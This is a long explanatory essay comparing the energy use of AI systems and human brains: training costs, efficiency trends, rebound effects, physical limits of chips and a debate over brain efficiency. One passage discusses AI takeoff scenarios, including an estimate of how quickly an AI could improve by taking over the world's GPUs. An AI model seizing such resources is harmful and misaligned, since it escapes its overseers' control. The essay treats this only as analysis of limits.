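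The training energy per user depends on how many people use the model. Divided among a billion people, Grok 4's 310 GWh would be 310 Wh each. If only 10,000 people used Apertus, each would account for 500 kWh of its original training, a seventh of what a brain uses in growing up. Models also have short working lives. Grok 4 would have to do as much work as 88,000 people do in their whole careers, or 3.5 million years of full-time work, before a newer model replaces it, for its final training run to use no more energy per hour of work than human brains use in growing up.

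Copying helps less when the thing to be learned is new or useful in only one place. A person's body uses about 220 kWh during three months of learning a new job, and would have used nearly all of it anyway. Updating Apertus to version 1.5 took about 1.1 GWh, five thousand times as much, although the updated model serves every user. An LLM can also process new material as part of a prompt, which takes far less energy. But this doesn't change its weights, so the material must be supplied again next time.

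### The dispute over Altman's remark

Sam Altman made his comparison on 20 February 2026, when asked about a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with human beings and wanted technology to "quietly recede into the background". *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an article carried by Kritik Bakış, replied, "You don't 'train a human.'" It described the comparison as a calculated position within the AI industry, noting that a week earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had likened model training to human evolution and everyday learning.

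These objections are mainly moral and don't contradict Altman's arithmetic. But the arithmetic is also weak if he is comparing one training run with one upbringing. Twenty years of food comes to about 17.5 MWh, and Grok 4's final training run used 18,000 times that. Altman's point holds only if the training energy is divided among a model's users. He then proposed comparing the energy used per answer after training, which excludes the energy used in learning.

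The moral objection does affect the accounting. Parents don't feed a child for twenty years to get questions answered, so handing a task to AI doesn't save the energy used in a person's upbringing, or the rest of the energy that person uses. Energy used to train an existing model is likewise irrelevant to the choice to use it, because that energy is already gone. Training energy still matters when a company decides whether to train the next model.

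Altman's appeal to evolution fails because it attributes to one person energy that should be divided among everyone who benefited from it. If the 100 billion people who have ever lived averaged 30 years at 100 watts, they used about 2.6 billion GWh, over eight million times the energy of Grok 4's final training run. Divided among them, that is 26 MWh per person, only one and a half times the energy of a single upbringing. The closest equivalent in AI is the research behind a model, which also produces methods that later models use. Anyone who divides a model's research energy among all its users must divide the energy of human evolution in the same way.

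## How fast AI energy efficiency is improving

The brain's energy efficiency is fixed, but AI's is improving quickly, so the comparisons so far will become outdated. The energy AI uses for a task of fixed difficulty seems to have been falling by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4 a year. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and software for the rest. AI's total electricity use is still growing because people give it more and harder work.

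The energy an AI system uses for a task depends on three things:

energy per task = (operations per task / operations per joule) × overhead

An LLM performs about two operations per weight used for each token it processes, including tokens in failed attempts. Developers reduce the total number of operations with smaller models, shorter reasoning and fewer failures. Chipmakers raise the number of operations per joule, although good batching software also helps by bringing a chip closer to its rated efficiency. Overhead is the energy used by the rest of the server and the building.

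### Chips and overhead

In October 2024 Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading accelerators was doubling every two years, a rise of about 40% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found slightly slower improvement in whole systems. Across 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025, rated performance per watt rose 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. An older Epoch AI study of accelerators from 2010 to 2023 found a doubling time of 3.0 years, or 26% a year, but it measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and so leaves out the gains from lower-precision number formats and specialised matrix units.

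Most of the recent gain seems to come from using fewer bits per number. At 16 bits, Nvidia's leading chip went from 1.4 trillion operations per joule with the H100 in 2022 to about 1.7 trillion with Rubin in 2026, or 5% a year (12% with Rubin's original power rating). At 8 bits, the figure rose from 2.8 to 7.6 trillion, or 28% a year. The gain exceeds the historical 40% a year only if the H100's 8-bit arithmetic is compared with Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic, which gives about 50%. Chipmakers can't repeat this step many times, because halving the bits twice more would leave one-bit numbers.

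Rated arithmetic may also understate progress on some kinds of work. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models, accounting for memory and the links between chips. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated arithmetic could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This measures capacity, not energy, but it suggests that memory is catching up with computing speed. Between 2010 and 2023, memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years.

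Reducing data centre overhead can save little more energy. Google's cooling and power conversion add 9% to the energy its computers use, so eliminating them would save about 8% of the total. Even in a data centre with Epoch AI's full multiplier of 2.44 for everything outside the GPUs, eliminating that overhead would be a one-time 2.44-fold gain, which chips improving in efficiency by 40% a year match in under three years.

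### Software

Software progress is harder to measure, because one has to hold the quality of the work constant while models change. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the price by multiplying the tokens each model used on the benchmark by the lowest available price per token, and included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They estimated that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year for science questions and competition mathematics.

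To isolate software progress, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the estimate for open-weight models, which leave less room for high profit margins because any company can host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. They interpret this as the fall in the number of operations a given task requires, which makes it the most useful of their figures for energy. But because it is calculated from the other two estimates, it also includes any errors in them.

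*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about 2.8-fold a year, halving every eight months or so, and with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold. The estimates look similar, but Epoch AI's is not directly comparable because it concerns training, while Gundlach and colleagues' concerns running the finished model. As a rule of thumb, the operations per token needed to run a model grow with the square root of the computation used to train it, so a 2.8-fold reduction in training computation would reduce the operations per token only about 1.7-fold.

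Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes where the savings come from. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, so each token needs fewer operations. Models can also learn to reason in fewer tokens. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. But the cost fell only about 3-fold, so each token had become nearly three times as expensive. If that was partly because the newer model was larger, energy use fell by less than token use.

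Elsworth and colleagues at Google report a much faster improvement, a 33-fold fall in the energy used for the median Gemini prompt in the year to May 2025. If chips contributed a factor of 1.4, everything else contributed a factor of about 24. But Google's figure is an average for a single model, so moving most users to a smaller one would lower it at once. The comparison also doesn't hold the difficulty of the prompts or the quality of the answers constant. It is good evidence that a large service can cut its energy use per prompt very quickly, but a poor guide to how fast the energy needed for a fixed task falls year after year.

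### Small models on local machines

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured energy directly. They tested models that use at most 20 billion weights per token, small enough for a powerful personal computer, on about a million chat and reasoning questions. Their main measure, accuracy divided by power draw, rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a 3.1-fold gain and better hardware a 1.7-fold gain.

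Accuracy per watt does not account for speed, even though a faster chip at the same power uses less energy per answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, the number of correct answers per joule, which is the inverse of the energy per success used earlier for GDPval. It rose 18-fold over 16 months, or nearly 9-fold a year. Models contributed a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 5.9.

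The hardware gain is less impressive than it appears. The device used to represent 2023 was Nvidia's Quadro RTX 6000, whose datasheet dates from March 2019, and the one for 2025 was Apple's M4 Max, from 2024. If the per-joule figure compares the same two devices, the 5.9-fold gain took over five years of chip development, or about 40% a year. The 3.1-fold gain from models also appears in the accuracy-per-watt figures, which cover two years, so it is about 1.8-fold a year. It comes from the success rate rising from 23.2% to 71.3%, which can't continue for long on the same questions because the rate can't exceed 100%.

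Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran these tests one question at a time. They also simulated a day of 80 million questions in which software sent easy ones to small local models and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, it cut energy use by 64% compared with sending everything to the large model. Routing questions this way also reduces the operations per task, and it requires no new model or chip.

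If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and software improves 1.8-fold, overall energy efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. Using Gundlach and colleagues' 3-fold estimate for software instead gives 4.2-fold. Both results assume that overhead stays constant, and some progress may be counted twice, because lower precision could count as a gain in either chips or software.

### Why a fall in price is not a fall in energy

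In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

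Electricity was probably a tiny part of the original price. If o3 used 5.46 Wh per question, Garland and Heneghan's average for deep problem solving, its electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost about 0.04 cents, or one seven-hundredth of the price. The rest paid for chips, buildings, staff, research and profit. Luna's price is about equal to that electricity cost, so it probably uses less energy per question than o3 did, but the difference can't be calculated from prices.

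Competition can reduce prices without saving any energy. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up. The slower rate may therefore be a better guide to technical progress, and it is close to the upper estimate for energy. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, pointed out that investors also let AI companies sell at a loss.

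Estimates of price also vary enormously with the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Zhu found that prices fell by about 10% a year when following the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, still far slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline. One reason for the difference may be that Roodman and Bye considered only the cheapest model at each score. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

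When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the annual rate of decline shifted by two-thirds. Any estimate of how fast AI becomes more energy-efficient "at fixed performance" depends on benchmarks in the same way. According to Epoch AI, distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, which would make progress look faster than it is.

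### When the gap would close

If AI hardware is behind by a factor *G* and improves by a factor *r* each year, it catches up after

*t* = ln *G* / ln *r*

years. For the H100's 36-fold gap per operation and an improvement of 40% a year, that is ln 36 / ln 1.4, or about 11 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would match the brain around 2033. But at 16 bits Rubin is still 29-fold behind, when the trend would have reduced the gap to about 9-fold by 2026. Starting again from Rubin gives 2036.

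How long the gap would take to close depends heavily on the starting point. The table shows the number of years at the rates of improvement for 32-bit arithmetic (26%), whole supercomputers (34%) and leading chips (40%).

| Starting point | Gap | At 26% a year | At 34% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 4-bit peak | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, at a fifth of its peak | 16 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
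| H100, 16-bit peak | 36 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| H100 with the rest of the data centre | 90 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| H100, if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3,600 | 35 | 28 | 24 |

If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the H100 already uses less energy per operation. If hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year, every factor of ten in the starting gap moves the date of parity by about seven years, so the 10,000-fold uncertainty about the brain makes the date uncertain by about 27 years. A precise date for parity per operation would therefore be meaningless. All of these projections also assume that the trend continues, and the longer ones may run into physical limits.

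The energy needed for a whole task should reach the brain's level much sooner, because better software also reduces it and the gap is smaller. GLM 5.2 used 247 Wh per successful GDPval task, compared with 64 or 135 Wh for the expert's brain. Chip improvements alone would close that gap in two to four years. If energy per task fell 2.5-fold a year, the gap would close in 8 to 18 months. If it fell 4.2-fold a year, that would take 5 to 11 months, and even a 36-fold gap would close in about two and a half years.

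These dates are for the AI system alone, but a person still has to check the work. For GDPval, the checker's brain used about 62 Wh per success, so even if the AI used no energy, the whole process would only just match the faster expert's 64 Wh. To reduce the energy used for checking, the AI has to fail less often or need less checking. Progress on a fixed task may also slow as the task gets older, as price declines do. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which models can't be good general agents, however well developers distil them.

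### Why total energy use still rises

Chips have become more efficient, but the computing power companies buy has grown faster than efficiency. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the performance of leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year while their energy efficiency rose 1.34-fold. This implies that their power needs grew 1.9-fold a year, close to the measured annual doubling. The growth has continued since. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

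Part of this growth comes from using AI for harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, the cost of running the leading models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per question.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last because he thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which take more computation every time a model is used. Charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model suggest that using 100 times as much computation while answering raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computation to achieve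 the same gain. Epoch AI replies that the charts have few data points and unlabelled axes, and that any given ability soon becomes cheap. Both can be right, because each ability gets cheaper after it appears, but people who always want the best model keep moving to a newer and more expensive one.

Agents have raised energy use further. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that long agent sessions now dominate traffic on commercial AI services. Hausfather's coding prompts each used about 600 times as much energy as a median chat prompt. If efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year, it would take about four and a half years to offset one user's move from chat to agents.

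### Testing the rebound argument

The rebound effect, also called the Jevons paradox, is a rise in total use when greater efficiency makes something cheaper. Let *e* be the energy per task, and suppose that the cost of a task falls in line with it. If each 1% fall in cost leads people to run about *ε*% more tasks, total energy use is proportional to

*e*^(1 − *ε*)

If *ε* is below 1, greater efficiency reduces total energy use. If it is above 1, total use rises.

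In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), the International Energy Agency reports that energy use per AI task is falling at a rate without precedent in the history of energy. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and use at AI-focused ones grew even faster, while global electricity demand grew 3%. The agency attributes the rise to more users and to energy-intensive uses such as agents. It expects electricity use to double by 2030 across all data centres and triple at AI-focused ones.

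If AI's energy use triples in five years, it grows about 25% a year. If energy per task falls 4.2-fold a year over the same period, the number of tasks has to grow 5.2-fold a year, measured in tasks of today's difficulty. By 2030 AI would be doing nearly 4,000 times as much work as in 2025. It is hard to believe that the number of similar tasks will grow that much, so either much of the growth will come from harder tasks or the efficiency gains will slow.

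If lower costs caused all of this growth, *ε* would be about 1.15, or about 1.25 with the slower efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year, and the rebound would be full. But people also use AI more because it can do more, and companies are building ahead of demand. The IEA puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025, with a 75% increase expected in 2026. If half the yearly growth rate would have occurred at constant cost, *ε* falls to about 0.6, and total energy use is lower than it would have been without the efficiency gains. The IEA's figures are strong evidence that efficiency gains haven't been enough to reduce AI's electricity use, but they can't show that efficiency caused the increase.

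The shortage of power also complicates the test. The IEA reports that grid connections, turbines, transformers and chips are limiting how fast data centres can expand. An operator without enough electricity to serve all its customers will use a more efficient model to serve more requests with the same power. While the shortage lasts, greater efficiency increases how much work AI does, and AI's electricity use depends on how fast new capacity is built.

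## How far efficiency can still improve

Conventional chips can probably become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100 before they reach physical limits. They would then be more efficient per operation than the brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, though probably not at the top of his range. Other kinds of hardware could in principle become much more efficient, but so far they have run only small language models or none at all.

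### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it loses information. As Physics World explains, erasing one bit releases at least

E = *kT* ln 2

Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A bit can be 0 or 1 before the computer erases it, but only 0 afterwards, so erasure halves the number of states the computer could be in. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states fall, so the number of states the surroundings could be in must at least double, which happens as they warm up. *Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the result "somewhat disputed", but writers on the limits of computing generally accept it.

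The Landauer limit applies only when a computation loses information. A chip that adds two 16-bit numbers and keeps only a 16-bit sum loses 16 bits, so it must release at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules as heat. An H100 uses about 0.52 picojoules for this kind of operation, eleven million times that minimum.

Chips use some of the energy above the Landauer limit to store bits reliably. At room temperature, random heat would constantly flip a switch that held its bit with only the Landauer energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more. Real logic gates use far more than that, between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules each time they change state, and nearly all of it becomes heat. A single arithmetic operation also switches many transistors, and the chip has to charge the wires between them. Sending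 one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, some 200 million times the Landauer limit.

### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and his co-authors wanted to know how much of this excess engineers could remove without abandoning CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips. They modelled the energy of one 4-bit operation as

E = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

The first term is for transistors, where *Q* is the energy per switch and *N* is the number of switches. The second is for wires, where *C* is the capacitance per metre, *L* is the average wire length and *V* is the voltage. Each switch is assumed to charge one wire.

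| Quantity | Most efficient case | Least efficient case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches (and wires) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The number of switches comes from a textbook circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. Only around a tenth of a chip's transistors switch each clock cycle, so about 30 of the 300 would switch. The upper figure allows for control circuits and other overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

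Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Their capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, because thinner wires have more resistance and better insulating materials tend to be brittle. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold improvement, and for the voltage to fall from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1. The theoretical minimum for a transistor is 0.036 volts, but at that level "on" and "off" are so alike that correcting the errors would probably use up the energy saved.

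The third possible power drain is leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. Eighty billion older transistors would leak about 520 watts, most of an H100's power rating. The same number of newer, fin-shaped transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt, so the model omits leakage.

Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent for 16-bit arithmetic is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, and in their summary Ho and colleagues put the remaining room at 50- to 1,000-fold. (The paper's printed range for the wires alone doesn't quite match its inputs, which allow a best case about ten times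 better. The central estimate comes from the simulation, so this slip shouldn't affect it.)

| | Trillion operations per joule | Central ceiling is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit peak | 1.4 | 207 |
| B200, 16-bit peak | 2.2 | 130 |
| Rubin at 2,300 W, 4-bit peak | 15 | 310 |
| Nvidia's 4-bit test chip | 96 | 49 |
| Brain, if it does 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.5 | 9,400 |
| Brain, if it does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 50 | 94 |
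| Brain, if it does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5,000 | about even |

The brain rows use the 4-bit ceiling because a synapse seems to store between 4 and 5 bits. On Carlsmith's central estimate, conventional chips could end up almost a hundred times as efficient as the brain per operation. At the top of his range, they would only just match it. In that case, better 16-bit chips alone could never close the H100's 3,600-fold gap at 16 bits. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would need about 17 years to get from Rubin's 4-bit efficiency to the ceiling.

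Real chips will probably fall short of the 200-fold gain. The model counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, not the long ones to memory, which use most of the energy when an LLM writes text for a few users. The industry's roadmap also projects much less progress, with transistor spacing shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, voltage falling only to 0.6 volts, and capacitance staying the same. In the formula, those changes would reduce the energy per wire by a factor of only 1.7. Most of the 200-fold gain would therefore have to come from much lower voltages or much less circuitry per operation, and nobody has shown how to achieve either in a chip that is also fast and cheap.

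The efficiency limit nevertheless allows far more computation than anyone can use today. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip at that limit, given all the energy the world used in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year, ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

Measured against the Landauer limit, the brain looks as wasteful as a chip. Carlsmith's limit method uses the limit only to set an upper bound on what the brain computes, and two physicists he consulted thought the true figure was far lower. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* records Riedel's view that the brain is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. He pointed out that some biological systems move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's notes on another conversation, Professor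 Kaplan compared the bound to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes on the forum LessWrong, disagrees, arguing in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limits for a device of its size. In three steps, Cannell adds up the least energy that the brain's work could take.

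It starts with the reliability of a single bit. If a bit has energy *E*, heat will flip it with a probability of roughly

*p* = e^(−*E*/*kT*)

A bit that uses 0.02 electronvolts (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), about the Landauer limit, is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts, it is wrong about 1% of the time. Errors become rare enough for a computer with billions of switches only at around 1 electronvolt. Cannell therefore takes 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy a reliable bit realistically needs.

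Sending signals along wires also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that each use one bit's energy to pass the signal on. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 with low voltages and elaborate error correction. Wires on real chips typically use between 10 and 100. The brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs around 1 watt at 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

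The last step concerns synapses, which Cannell regards as analogue multipliers. In this model, a synapse represents a number as an amount of electric charge, so precision requires many ions to average out the noise. The number of ions needed grows roughly as 2^(2*b*) for *b* bits of precision. Eight bits takes tens of thousands of ions, close to the number that cross the membrane when a synapse receives a signal. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, this adds 0.1 to 1 watt.

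The total is between a few tenths of a watt and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, which is about ten times the total. The measured figure of 20 watts is at least ten times the total and perhaps closer to a hundred times.

### The inference to a slower takeoff

Cannell's interest in brain efficiency comes from a dispute about AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. If so, an AI that had just matched a person could still gain enormously from better hardware. Cannell replies that if the brain is already close to the limit, AI will reach human level only when engineers have used up most of the available improvement, leaving little for a sudden leap.

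*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, April 2023) argues against a million-fold improvement on the brain's energy efficiency. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts uses about 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A million-fold improvement would leave less than 1 electronvolt, which isn't enough for even one reliable switch, let alone a multiplication.

The same post estimates an upper limit on how fast an AI could improve by taking over existing chips. Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He assumed that training a human-level system takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and that each further step up takes ten times as much as the last. An AI controlling all of those GPUs would then need more than a week for its first step at the top of that range, but could manage perhaps three steps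 in a week at the bottom. These numbers are now out of date, since Grok 4's final training run alone took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

### Replies to Cannell

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's physics. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names three winners: the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, the physicist Steven Byrnes, and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS estimate.

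In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil accepts that a stable bit needs far more than the Landauer energy, but argues that a well-designed device could recover most of the bit's energy when erasing it. Physics requires only the Landauer energy, *kT* ln 2, to become heat. Cannell replies that the brain and every conventional computer waste all the energy used for each bit.

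DaemonicSigil and Cannell continued the argument under DaemonicSigil's later post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. The post describes a procedure that lowers the barrier between a bit's two states and then slowly raises the energy of one of them, so that the bit settles in the other almost every time. Cannell suspected that the procedure achieved only a low average energy use over many unreliable erasures, and that moving the barrier used energy that hadn't been counted. Mike Frank, a specialist in low-energy computing whom both had cited, then joined the discussion and said that erasure close to the Landauer limit is possible in theory but generally takes longer, and that most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls. DaemonicSigil therefore seems to be right that physics allows reliable erasure near the limit, though Cannell's doubts seem to hold for any chip that someone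 could buy.

Cannell puts the minimum energy for an 8-bit multiplication in an analogue synapse at about 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil replies that computers don't have to multiply with analogue parts, and that the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell objects that this figure leaves out the thousands of switches and connecting wires in an actual multiplier.

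The CMOS model allows a rough check of Cannell's figure. If the number of switches grows with the square of the number of bits, an 8-bit multiplication needs 120 to 12,000 switches. At the switching energies that Ho and colleagues consider possible, the multiplication would use between about 20 and 75,000 electronvolts, not counting wires. Cannell's figure is well inside that range, so it is a reasonable guess for conventional hardware but not a minimum.

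A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* found it implausible that the brain's efficiency is close to the best possible, because each signal at a synapse involves some 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell has to pump back afterwards. Cannell's answer is that a synapse doesn't only pass on a bit but also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, which would take a digital circuit 10,000 to 100,000 transistors. Another commenter replied that the work needed to simulate something isn't work the thing itself does. For example, a box of gas performs no floating-point operations, even though simulating it might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cannell's answer seems to me the weakest point in his case, because all of the ions count as useful only if the brain needs 8-bit precision.

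Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains that chips use so much energy because they send a bit by charging a whole wire, and the energy lost grows with the square of the wire's voltage. About 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the electrical noise in the wire. But the transistor at the far end needs around 500 millivolts to switch, so chipmakers run the wire at 500 millivolts too, which loses roughly half a million times more energy than the signal requires.

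Byrnes lists several ways around this, including tiny converters that raise the voltage at the end of each wire and mechanical switches that respond to a few millivolts. Some have worked in a laboratory, but he doesn't expect any of them in commercial chips soon. He thinks Cannell's tiles give roughly the right answer for today's wires only by coincidence.

Erdil asked for the limit to be tested against real cables. If it applied to wires in general, no cable should beat it, and he doubted that one would. A user called spxtr did the calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, which can carry up to 160 billion bits a second and turns 0.906 watts of a 1-watt input into heat. That is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure.

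Cannell responded that such a cable is thousands of times thicker than the wires on a chip, and that he had always made an exception for bulky alternatives such as optical links. He also regretted having called the limit "fundamental". He wrote under Byrnes's post that he had meant a trade-off in which wires can use less energy only by being larger or slower. His best evidence is that thin axons and copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit and nanometre, although evolution and engineers arrived at them separately.

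When a commenter complained that "thermodynamic limits" suggested a much stronger claim, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". In his second post on Yudkowsky, he says outright that the brain is not near the limits for reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits. Gietelink Oldenziel once gave a talk in support of Cannell's view, but later became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

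I still find a narrower claim fairly convincing, which is that no conventional chip will be half a million times as efficient as a brain. Ho and colleagues' ceiling implies a possible advantage of around a hundredfold, with a wide margin of error. That is more than Cannell allows but far less than Yudkowsky suggested.

The inference to a slow takeoff is much weaker, even if one accepts the physics. Energy efficiency limits how much computing can be done per watt, but an AI developer can buy more power and more chips, or write better software. Cannell concedes that his case against large software gains is "softer and less quantitative". Critics in the comments noted that the brain's power use was limited by how much food our ancestors could find and how large a head a mother could give birth to, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Byrnes didn't think the dispute over wires mattered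 for AI risk at all. Cannell's physics does count against one scenario, in which an AI redesigns its hardware and gains a factor of a million within days.

### Spiking chips

Cannell expects efficient AI hardware to end up resembling a brain. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs from their efficiency ceiling, along with all analogue, optical and reversible hardware. These designs merit separate discussion because most of them aim to reduce the energy used to move data, which the ceiling largely leaves out.

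Intel's Loihi 2 chip imitates the brain's sparse activity. Each core holds a group of artificial neurons together with their weights. A neuron sends a message only when it fires, so a silent neuron triggers no memory reads or arithmetic.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all LLMs, are a poor fit for neuromorphic chips because most of their artificial neurons are active for every token. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different kind of network, which replaces most multiplications with additions and carries a running memory from one token to the next. In preliminary results, a model with 370 million weights running on Loihi 2 produced up to three times as many tokens per second as a transformer on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy.

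A twofold saving is modest for a chip designed for efficiency, and it would probably disappear in a comparison with a large GPU serving hundreds of users. Developers would also have to retrain their models in an unfamiliar form, without knowing whether it still works in models a thousand times larger. Chipmakers can hardly justify mass production until someone shows that it does.

### Memory beside the arithmetic

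IBM's NorthPole uses ordinary digital arithmetic but no external memory. It spreads 224 megabytes of memory among 256 cores, so each weight is close to the circuit that uses it. Unlike a GPU, it doesn't need large batches, so it can be fast with very few users.

The drawback is limited capacity. The IBM paper *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration for Low-Latency and Energy-Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts. It runs three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. If each copy serves 28 users at once, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens a second, at 1 joule per token.

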